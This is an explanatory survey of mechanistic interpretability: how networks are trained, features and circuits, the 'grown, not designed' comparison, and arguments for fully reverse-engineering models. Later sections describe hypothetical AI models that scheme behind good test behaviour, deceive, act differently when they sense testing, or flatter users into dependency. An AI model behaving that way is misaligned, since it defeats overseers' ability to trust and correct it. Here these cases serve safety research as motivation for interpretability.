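# Mechanistic interpretability: reverse-engineering neural networks that were grown, not designed

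## What a trained network is, and what it means to reverse-engineer one

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out which algorithms the network runs. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Neural networks underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, along with most modern image recognition and translation. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts the numbers, but they do not pick the numbers, and mostly they cannot explain why a particular set gives good answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

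Researchers do some of this work out of curiosity and much of the rest for safety, because a model can pass its developers' tests for reasons the tests do not reveal. They disagree about how fully a network can be explained and how fully it needs to be. Some want to account for everything a network computes, while others study its internals only as far as a practical problem requires. Some critics think individual components are the wrong level at which to explain a network.

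### How training sets the numbers

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training sets and that determine what the network computes. Before training, a program fills them in at random, so the network's first outputs are noise. The developers choose an objective, a formula that produces a score, called the loss, for how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. In the first phase of a language model's training, the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to whatever comes next in a real text. The training program lowers the loss by gradient descent. For every parameter, it calculates how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, then moves the parameter a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

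One training step can be done by hand for a network with only two parameters, w₁ and w₂. The network multiplies its input x by w₁ and replaces the result with zero if it is negative, giving h. It then multiplies h by w₂ to get the output y. Suppose the random starting values are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, and a training example pairs the input 2 with the desired output 3.

- The network computes h = 0.5 × 2 = 1 and y = 1 × 1 = 1. With squared error as the loss, the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4.
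- The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. By the chain rule, the slope for w₂ is −4 × h = −4, and the slope for w₁ is −4 × w₂ × x = −8.
- Both slopes are negative, so both parameters should rise. With a step size of 0.01, w₂ becomes 1.04 and w₁ becomes 0.58.
- The same input now gives h = 1.16 and y ≈ 1.21, and the loss has fallen from 4 to about 3.22.

If the program repeats the step on this example until the error vanishes, the parameters settle near w₁ = 1.09 and w₂ = 1.38, whose product is 1.5. If the two starting values are swapped, the parameters settle near 1.38 and 1.09 instead. Either way, the network multiplies positive inputs by 1.5. Nobody chose the pair, and neither number means much without the other. Testing the network only on positive inputs would not reveal that it outputs 0 for every negative one, although the two parameters and the rule for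 h make that obvious. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and their behavior is not obvious from reading them.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. Researchers call this the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine its prediction of the next token.

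The numbers in these vectors are called activations, and the network's components produce them while processing a particular input. Unlike parameters, activations change from one prompt to the next.

Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. A head turns the vector at each position into three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and copies more of the value from positions whose keys match better. The second part, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a set of neurons that works on each position separately. It multiplies the running vector by one matrix, applies a simple rule such as "replace negatives with zero" to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to write the result back.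 A neuron is a single unit in that middle stage, and its activation is one number. The two-parameter network above is an MLP with one neuron.

Every component adds its output to the running vector, so the vector after layer ℓ is a sum:

h_ℓ = h₀ + (everything the attention heads wrote in layers 1 to ℓ) + (everything the neuron layers wrote in layers 1 to ℓ)

Here h₀ is the starting vector. Barez and colleagues regard this sum as central to the field, because it lets researchers ask what any one head or neuron layer contributed. (It leaves out a rescaling step, which for a fixed input mostly just reweights the contributions.)

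The prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" illustrates how attention heads and neuron layers work together. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the vector at the "Jordan" position comes to hold "the current token is Jordan" and "the previous token is Michael". Only an attention head can have brought in the second item. Neuron layers then use this combination as a key in something like a database lookup, and write "basketball" into the vector, along with other facts such as "Chicago". The network makes its prediction from the last position, at "of", so attention heads must then carry "basketball" there.

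### Features, circuits and interventions

In that example, "basketball" is a feature, meaning a property of the input or an intermediate result that the network represents internally. Researchers usually look for a feature as a direction in the activations, which is a particular weighted combination of the numbers in a vector. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as looking up Jordan's sport.

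The definition of a feature is not settled. Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team before co-founding Anthropic, has worried that defining features as properties people can name leaves out features people do not understand. He also objects to counting any function of the input as a feature, because a "car and cat detector" would then qualify as readily as a car detector. Barez and colleagues add the condition that changing a feature's activation should change the behaviour associated with it.

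That condition matters because finding a feature is easier than showing that the network uses it. A common way to find one is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the network's activations. A researcher might record activations on thousands of sentences, some about Texas and some not, and train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about whether a sentence is about Texas, but that information could still be a by-product that no later component uses.

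Researchers intervene on a network to establish what causes its behaviour. Ablation removes or neutralises a component to see how behaviour changes. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. For example, researchers can record what a component produces on a question about Oakland, insert it while the network processes the same question about Dallas, and see whether the answer changes to the one for Oakland. Steering adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts one, to change behaviour.

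*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment of this general kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorised the answer, "Austin", or it could have worked out the state first and then the capital. Features for Texas were active while it answered, which fits the two-step account but doesn't rule out memorisation, since a model with a memorised answer might activate Texas features too. So the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features and left the question unchanged. The answer changed to "Sacramento". A direct link from Dallas to Austin would not produce that change, so the answer depended at least partly on the intermediate step.

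The same researchers also intervened while the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. Features for "rabbit", a possible rhyme, were active before the line began. When they subtracted these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which does not rhyme.

Interventions can also mislead. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that researchers have used patching to pinpoint where a model stores certain facts. Yet even when the evidence for one location is strong, they can sometimes change the model's stored facts by altering a different part. A successful intervention shows that a component can affect the answer, but not that it is the only one that matters. Anthropic also acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even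 on short prompts.

### What counts as mechanistic

The field aims to explain the algorithm a network runs: which intermediate results it computes, which components compute them, and how these lead to the output. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Neel Nanda describes the work as going from learned weights to algorithms that humans can interpret.

Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic only if it examines the network's internals and supports causal claims with interventions. Benchmarks fail the first condition because they record only outputs, and two models may produce identical outputs in very different ways, one by a sound general method and the other by a brittle shortcut. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also excludes techniques that highlight the words or pixels with the most influence on an answer. It classes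 them as attributional and reserves "mechanistic" for work that uncovers the causal path from inputs to outputs. A probe on its own fails the second condition, but it can become part of a mechanistic argument once someone intervenes on the direction it found. In practice, researchers use the label more loosely, and much of the work described this way shows only that some intervention changes some behaviour.

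### Where the field came from

Researchers were looking inside networks long before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. Barez and colleagues start their history in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions particular kinds of network could represent. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread concepts over several neurons, with individual neurons encoding interpretable features. In the 1990s researchers extracted finite state automata (simple, fully explicit machines) from networks that process sequences, which was effectively reverse engineering. By 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus had shown that the early layers of an image classifier detect edges while deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. Soon afterwards, other researchers found single neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. Probing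 flourished between 2016 and 2019.

The modern programme took shape in March 2020, when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying individual neurons and weights as biologists study cells. The researchers, then at OpenAI, had spent thousands of hours on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They made three claims, which they called "deliberately speculative". The first was that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. The third, which they named universality, was that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

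Their best case for features was a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. When the researchers generated images to excite one of these neurons as strongly as possible, they got curves. When they gradually rotated a photograph that excited one detector, that detector stopped responding and the one for the next orientation started. The weights were also consistent with curve detection. At each point along its curve, a detector has positive connections to simpler curve detectors with a matching orientation and negative connections to those with the opposite orientation. The researchers then set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, using only their understanding of how it worked, and the result closely mimicked the original. They conceded that many smaller weights remained unexplained, and that some rare stimulus other than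 curves might also excite the neurons.

A more elaborate circuit detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other before later neurons combine them. Another detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, but the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. The researchers called this superposition. They hypothesized that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. They suggested this also explains polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things that seem unrelated. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight represents 25 connections that researchers can't consider separately.

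Olah and colleagues admitted that their evidence for universality was anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and a few other low-level features in several image classifiers with different designs. A weak form of the claim has since held up: similar attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models, according to Barez and colleagues. There is less support for the idea that models' internal representations converge, and recent studies have found the similarity measurements behind it to be fragile. If only the weak form is true, even a complete understanding of one model might not carry over to its successor.

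All of this was on a small scale. In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah guessed that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters.

### The comparison with a compiled program

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions that people mostly can't read. Reverse engineers work backwards from the binary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah argues that researchers face much the same job with a neural network, and matches the parts of the two problems as follows.

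| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron, or a feature's direction |

The comparison with ordinary programs gives a reason to think the project is possible. Nobody can understand a language model by checking its response to every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. Ordinary programs also accept too many inputs to test, but people can understand them because the code is a finite description of what the program does with every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description of what the network does with every input.

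The comparison with software also shows why reverse-engineering a network is difficult. A reader can't interpret an instruction like y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Likewise, a parameter determines how one activation affects another, but it has no meaning to us until we know what the two activations represent. A reverse engineer has to divide memory into variables and work out what each one stands for, without the names the programmer gave them. Olah concludes that dividing activations into parts that people can understand separately is arguably the central task of the field, and that polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to it. The comparison begins to weaken here, because programming practice and hardware both encourage memory layouts in which most bytes represent a single thing. In a network, the rule applied to each neuron separately gives features some tendency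 to line up with neurons. No such rule is applied to the individual entries of the running vector, so a feature there can lie along any direction.

Olah himself named a bigger difference in a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Software starts with a goal, someone writes source code to meet it, and a compiler turns the code into a binary. Training a network goes directly from the objective to the parameters, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Talk of recovering the source is therefore slightly misleading, because there is no original to check a reconstruction against, and a network may have no readable equivalent of source code. Olah expected that reverse-engineering any interesting network would probably be harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, with no prior knowledge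 of it. He thought it might still be possible. But the kernel's programmers understood what they were writing, whereas gradient descent starts from random numbers and a score, so many researchers would sooner compare training to gardening than to programming.

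## What it means to say that a network is grown, and how far the comparison holds

Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, made the gardening comparison in plain terms to Quanta Magazine: "Put a tomato seed into the ground and you get a tomato plant." You water it and weed around it, he said, but "how on earth does that tomato plant work?" Gardeners can grow good tomatoes every year without knowing how the plant works.

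Olah has done much to spread the idea that neural networks are grown. In a 2024 interview, part of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said of them that "we don't program, we don't make them, we grow them". He compared the architecture (the layout of layers, attention heads and neurons) to a scaffold that circuits grow on, and the training objective to the light they grow towards.

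In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeats Olah's saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He likens them to a plant or a bacterial colony. Developers set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that emerges, and they find it hard to explain. "Grown, Not Crafted" is also the title of a chapter in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* contrast modern AIs with "traditional handcrafted software".

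The parts of gardening and training match up roughly as follows. The first two rows are Olah's, and the rest extend his picture.

| Growing a plant | Training a network |
|---|---|
| Scaffold or trellis | Architecture |
| Light | Objective |
| Soil and water | Training data |
| Seed | Random starting parameters |
| Growth | Many small changes to the parameters by gradient descent |
| Pruning | Later training, for example on people's ratings of the answers |

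The seed is the weakest part of the comparison. A tomato seed's genome makes it grow into a tomato plant rather than a bean plant. A network's random starting parameters contain nothing about language or images, so nearly everything specific about the trained network comes from the data and the objective. Training is also more intrusive than gardening, because the training program can change every parameter at every step, while a gardener never touches a plant's individual cells. Networks are also much easier to study in one respect, because researchers can read every parameter and activation, and nobody can do anything similar for a tomato plant.

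### A designed system beside a trained one

Amodei contrasts AI with a food delivery app, which lets him tip his driver because a person programmed it to. The table below compares the tipping feature with a chatbot's habit of flattering its users, which no developer intended.

| | Tipping in a delivery app | Flattery in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Someone wrote down that customers can add a tip and that the driver receives it. | Developers wrote an objective, such as producing answers that people rate highly. It does not mention flattery. |
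| Modules | The tipping code sits in its own files and exchanges a few agreed values with the payment code. | The network has layers and attention heads, but nobody assigned any of them to flattery. |
| Named variables | A programmer named one value "tip amount". | There may be a direction in the activations for flattery. Researchers have to find it and work out what it means. |
| Reason for a part | The programmer, or a note in the code, can say why a line is there. | A parameter has its value because changes in that direction lowered the loss, given all the other parameters at the time. |
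| Tests | A tester can run the tip calculation alone, with a tip of zero or a very large one. | A tester can prompt the whole model. To test the responsible part, someone must first identify it. |
| Repair | A programmer corrects the faulty line and reruns the tests. | Developers train the model further or edit its internals, then check what else has changed. |

The left-hand column looks orderly because designers have to understand the parts in order to build the whole. Adrian Thompson explains this for electronic circuits in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). Engineers can't track every physical interaction in a chip while designing it, so they divide the system into parts they can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher and higher levels. Gradient descent doesn't require anyone to understand the parts,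 so it favours a tidy division only if that also lowers the loss.

The difference probably matters most in practice when a network needs repair. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that training often rewarded language models for flattering the user. If engineers crafted AIs, they could try to build in the goal of making the user's life better. Gradient descent instead strengthens whichever mechanism most easily improves the score, and flattery may be easier to reach than helpfulness. Removing the mechanism afterwards is also difficult, because a network can contain backups whose locations engineers don't know, unlike those in an aircraft. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found models with many independent clusters of components doing exactly the same thing, and have seen "emergent self-repair", in which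 other components took over the functions of a part that researchers had switched off.

### The argument from growth to reverse-engineering

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, begin with much the same slogan, "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown". They infer that researchers typically don't know how their models perform a task, and so must study them as physicists study the weather, by observation, conjecture and experiment. With a premise about safety that Amodei supplies, the full argument runs like this:

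1. Training, not a designer, produces the algorithms that a network runs.
2. So nobody knows those algorithms when training ends, and anyone who wants to know them has to study the finished network.
3. People need to know them, because for some purposes a network's behaviour is not enough to go on.
4. People are capable of understanding them.
5. Therefore, researchers must reverse-engineer networks.

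The slogan on its own gives only the first premise and most of the second.

### How much developers decide

Developers make more decisions than the comparison to a growing seed suggests. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Sean Trott points out that people know a language model's objective, its training procedure and the exact arithmetic that turns an input into a prediction. For the most open models, anyone can also look up the training data and the final parameters. OpenAI's employees presumably have the same information about ChatGPT, though it may be spread over many people. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions, give it human feedback and reward it for working through hard problems step by step.

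Developers can make some confident predictions from these choices without looking inside the model. A developer who removes all Hungarian text from the data can be fairly sure that the model will translate Hungarian badly. But according to Trott, the choices don't explain why a model acquires abilities that nobody trained it for, or how its parameters produce them.

He illustrates this with an imaginary machine of cogs and levers. Its builders train it to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes in response to various inputs, and find to their surprise that it has also learned to drive. They know every cog and the training procedure, and have plausible guesses about why the driving emerged, but they can't say which cogs make the machine go forwards or backwards.

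Trott has mixed feelings about the word "grown". It quickly conveys that people can create something without fully understanding it, but not what they fail to understand or why. He would rather say directly that engineers know what a model was trained to do and how it was trained, but not always why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them. That seems a better starting point for an argument, because disputes about whether "experts understand AI" often confuse knowing how a model is trained with knowing how the trained model works. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how an engineer who hears that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI may take this to mean that nobody understands training, and object.

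The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the opposite mistake when it told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque models. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, also from the book's supplement, researchers working on that problem at leading AI companies rejected the claim outright.

The developers' choice of data also bears on another claim Yudkowsky and Soares base on growth, that AIs will have strange values nobody can predict or control. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the book, objects that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AIs by hand. If the conclusion holds either way, it can't depend on growth. She adds that growth may even count against it, because today's most capable models learn from human writing, which carries human values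 and ways of thinking. When chatbots have flattered users into dependency, the reason was easy to understand, since flattery increases engagement, which makes money.

Collier's objection doesn't affect premise 1. Training on human text may make a model's behaviour more familiar, but it doesn't reveal which algorithm produces that behaviour.

### Whether design brings understanding

Premise 2's step from "nobody designed it" to "nobody knows how it works" is fair for a newly trained network, but the contrast with designed systems is less sharp than the table of tipping and flattery implies. A large program can contain millions of lines by people who have since left, and its current maintainers may spend weeks finding out why it fails. In *Build to Last*, Jeremy Howard (2025) worries that developers who use AI to write software are giving up the practices that lead to understanding it, while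 chief executives boast of teams generating 10,000 lines of AI-written code a day. Someone usually once knew why a line of handwritten code was there, but perhaps no one ever knew that about code that an AI wrote and nobody read. Such code is still in a language made for human readers, though, with named variables.

A commenter on the forum post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* suggests dividing engineered artifacts by whether people can straightforwardly answer questions about why they behave as they do. People can do this for planes, bridges and the Linux kernel, but not for plant cultivars, most pharmaceutical drugs or trained models. This division fits the facts better than one between grown and made, because chemists manufacture drugs with great precision, yet often nobody can say in full why a drug works.

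Medicine also gives a reason to doubt premise 3. Doctors prescribe drugs based on clinical trials, even when nobody knows the mechanism, and it isn't obvious why behavioural tests shouldn't be enough for networks too. Amodei answers that a model might be deceptive. He compares testing for deceit by talking to the model with trying to identify terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but no one should rely on them. The comparison with medicine fails here because a model's output can depend on hints in the prompt that it is being tested, whereas a pill's chemistry is the same inside and outside a trial. Amodei also mentions mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain a decision.

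So the "must" in the conclusion depends on what someone wants from the network. Someone who wants to rule out deception has a strong reason to look inside, but if the goal is decent translations of restaurant menus, it is enough to compare a few hundred of them with a human translator's.

### Whether people can understand what grows

Premise 4 gets the least support from the fact that networks are grown. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms a network uses to generalise, that is, to handle inputs outside its training data. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. They also allow that a network may have memorised some of its answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb, in which case even a correct explanation might not be very illuminating.

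Growth doesn't rule the principle out. Biologists have explained much about organisms that nobody designed. The curve detectors in image classifiers also grew, and researchers could read how they worked from the weights. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Olah says that monkeys have curve detectors too. He also mentions neurons that respond where fine detail borders a smooth area, which researchers found first in artificial networks and later in rodents. He suspects that training tends to arrive at natural ways of dividing up a problem, but he calls this wild speculation from a few data points.

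A network may contain something people can understand even if researchers have studied it carefully and failed to understand it. A well-known experiment on a computer chip shows why.

### A documented chip, studied as if it were a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The 6502 and the nearly identical 6507 ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. Another team had already removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so researchers could simulate the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

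They began with lesions, forcing each transistor permanently on in turn and checking whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of the three games. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 186 transistors stopped only one game, and the remaining 200 or so stopped two. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from results like these that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. The transistors make up adders and other simple circuits that any program can use, and the pattern would probably not carry over to other games.

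Recording the transistors' activity also gave results that were easy to over-interpret. The switching rate of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as a neuron in the visual cortex may respond to a particular kind of image. Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors, none of which has a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. They also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The matches were real, but Jonas and Kording learned little from them about how the chip processes information.

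They knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and has its arithmetic unit operate on the contents of small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy, even with perfect data.

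Several of the methods closely resemble those used in interpretability research. Ablating a component is a lesion study, and finding which inputs excite a neuron measures its tuning. The chip had a clear, readable explanation, but the methods didn't reveal it. Failure to explain a network is therefore weak evidence that it has no readable explanation. The experiment should worry optimists just as much, because the result about the 186 transistors would have been publishable even though it didn't explain the chip.

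Jonas and Kording do not claim that nobody could understand the chip from the outside. They ran whole games, each of which uses many parts of the chip at once, and they think lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled which code the chip was running. They also note that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. Controlling what the system processes is much easier with a neural network, because researchers can write any prompt they like, including pairs that differ only in the name of a city. Knowing which parts to search for is harder, because nobody has a list of the parts a language model should contain.

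### A circuit that nobody designed

The 6502 followed a designer's logic that someone could recover. In the 1990s, Thompson used an automatic process to produce a circuit without such a logic. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, and it was built on a chip whose cells software can rewire. The process could use a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell computed and how it connected to its four neighbours.

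Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played the chip five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string by how much the chip's average output voltage differed between the tones. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by combining and randomly altering strings, favouring those with higher scores. Thompson's earlier attempts had failed because they recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not raise the score.

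The task was hard because Thompson allowed no clock and no extra components, and each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the periods of the tones are around 100,000 times longer. Many people thought it couldn't work. No circuit in the first generation showed any ability. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect apart from rare spikes, which disappeared at around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, and Thompson worked on something else during that time.

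Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered by fixing as many as possible at constant values without harming performance. He could fix all but 32. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic effects. A human designer would have excluded such effects because they make a circuit impossible to reason about, but the procedure scored circuits only on their results.

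The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree temperature range the chip had been exposed to during the run, but its output began to flicker when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the final population to another corner of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. After 100 more generations there, performance was perfect again.

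Later analysis showed that much of the circuit could be described as ordinary logic gates, and that the unconnected cells lay beside signal paths where tiny delays were critical. But the analysts could not explain how the circuit measures time. Whenever the incoming signal goes high, all activity in the circuit stops within about 20 nanoseconds. When the signal drops again, much later, the output soon takes the correct value for how long the signal was high, although the analysts found no activity that might have kept track of the time. Their best guess was that electric charge slowly built up somewhere in the silicon. Even without a complete explanation, they could say that the circuit was very unlikely to go wrong after months of use, because every cycle of the input returns it to the same known state.

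A neural network resembles Thompson's circuit in that an automatic process produced both by keeping changes that improved a score, regardless of how they improved it. But a network is easier to study. Its parameters and architecture completely define its computation, so it has no counterpart to an influence that leaks through the circuit's power supply. Its architecture also restricts which parts can interact. Within a single pass, a neuron in a late layer can't affect one in an earlier layer, whereas Thompson's cells could form loops in any direction. The architecture, which Olah calls a scaffold, imposes some of the constraints that a designer's rules impose on an ordinary chip, but it doesn't determine what the components inside it compute.

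A trained network comes with no design to consult, and knowing how developers trained it doesn't make up for that. Someone who needs to know which algorithm it runs has to investigate, and should not assume that its parts will resemble those an engineer would have chosen. The comparison with growing supports these conclusions, but it doesn't establish whether people can understand what they find, or how much of it they need to understand. Researchers have to find out both by analyzing actual networks.

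## The case for complete reverse-engineering

The most demanding aim in the field is to explain everything a network computes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes this as completely specifying the network's computation, perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode. Olah pictured something similar while he was at OpenAI. According to the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Olah thought the recovered code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but readable and faithful to what the network computes.

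Some researchers have since turned to smaller goals, including a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda, who explained the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In December 2025 Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original aim in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Supporters of that aim now call it ambitious interpretability.

### Telling apart explanations that predict the same behaviour

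Programmers can investigate why a program misbehaves by printing a few values while it runs, or by using a debugger, which pauses the program and lets them inspect its variables. Gao writes that people who switch to a debugger notice wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making. Studying a network through its outputs is like printing values, because each experiment gives only a few bits of information and the resulting picture can mislead. Gao worries most about scheming, in which a model behaves well only because doing so serves a hidden goal. A scheming model and an honest one might give the same answers on every test.

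Researchers who look inside can also fool themselves if they start from a guess and search for signs of it. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier with a dog head detector. The layers just before it have detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, but none for whole heads. A probe trained on one of those earlier layers will still find a "dog head" direction, because a snout, fur and eyes together predict a dog head very accurately. Someone who had guessed that the layer detects dog heads would mistake the probe's success for confirmation.

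Olah proposes starting from features and weights and working upwards, so that researchers can break any larger claim into claims about circuits small enough to check. He doesn't expect them to work at that level all the time. Mathematicians rarely write proofs from the axioms, and programmers rarely write machine instructions, but both can do so when they need to check something.

This is a good reason to be able to examine any part of a network closely, but a weaker reason to examine all of it, since a programmer with a debugger fixes most bugs without reading the whole program. A commenter on Gao's essay says a plan for better debugging would look quite different from a plan for full understanding. The best reply is probably that programming languages restrict which parts of a program can change a given variable, so a programmer can safely ignore most of the code. Someone studying a polysemantic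 neuron has no such guarantee about the features they ignore.

### Whether the knowledge carries over to future systems

Gao's other reason is that future AI will probably look very different from today's models, so researchers should prefer knowledge that will still apply to it. People sometimes fix broken software by changing vaguely relevant settings until it works, and such fixes tend to fail later without warning. A method for making a model behave well can fail in the same way if its developers don't know why it works. If they did know, they could tell which changes to the model would break the method.

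Olah's version of this argument rests on universality. If it holds, each feature or circuit that researchers identify helps them understand the next model. His favourite example in language models is the induction head. When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, this attention head finds the token that followed it last time and copies it. If an article has already mentioned "Leo Gao", an induction head helps the model predict "Gao" after the next "Leo". In his 2023 talk, Olah said that most induction heads form within a short period of training, and that they cause a visible bump in the loss curve of every transformer he had seen that had enough layers to form them.

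The critique *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) objects that researchers mostly use interpretability to explain models after the fact, and that it has shown little power to predict. Induction heads fit this objection rather well, since published loss curves already showed the bump before anyone explained it. Olah sets a higher standard, writing that a theory of small parts proves its worth when it predicts where a large-scale law will fail, as the ideal gas law fails when a gas condenses into a liquid.

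According to Hubinger's 2019 account, Olah expected models' concepts to become clearer as the models improved, until they reached roughly human level, and then to become increasingly alien. If he was right, findings from today's models may transfer least to models beyond human level, which people most need to understand. Methods might transfer better. Gao hopes that a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

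### Ruling out a behaviour

The argument that most clearly requires a complete account is Olah's. He thinks that what people most want from safety research is a statement roughly like this one:

For every situation the model could be in, the model will not deliberately lie.

Tests cannot establish that a model never lies. If a model lies on one prompt in a billion, a developer who tries a million random prompts has about a 99.9% chance of seeing no lies. A deceptive model could be even harder to catch because, as Hubinger points out in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), it might misbehave only in situations that are very hard to simulate.

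Olah suggests going through the network's features instead of its possible inputs. The argument would have these steps:

1. List every feature that the network represents.
2. Find the circuits that each feature takes part in.
3. Show that none of those circuits produces a deliberate lie.

Researchers need to know how a network uses its feature for lying. Looking for a network without such a feature would not help, because a model needs one to follow the plot of a detective novel.

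Hubinger explains why partial knowledge of a network isn't enough to rule out a plan to deceive. Someone who has explained 99% of the network can answer most questions about its parts, such as what a particular attention head does. But whether it contains a plan to deceive is a question about the whole network, because the plan might be in the remaining 1% or in the way the explained parts interact.

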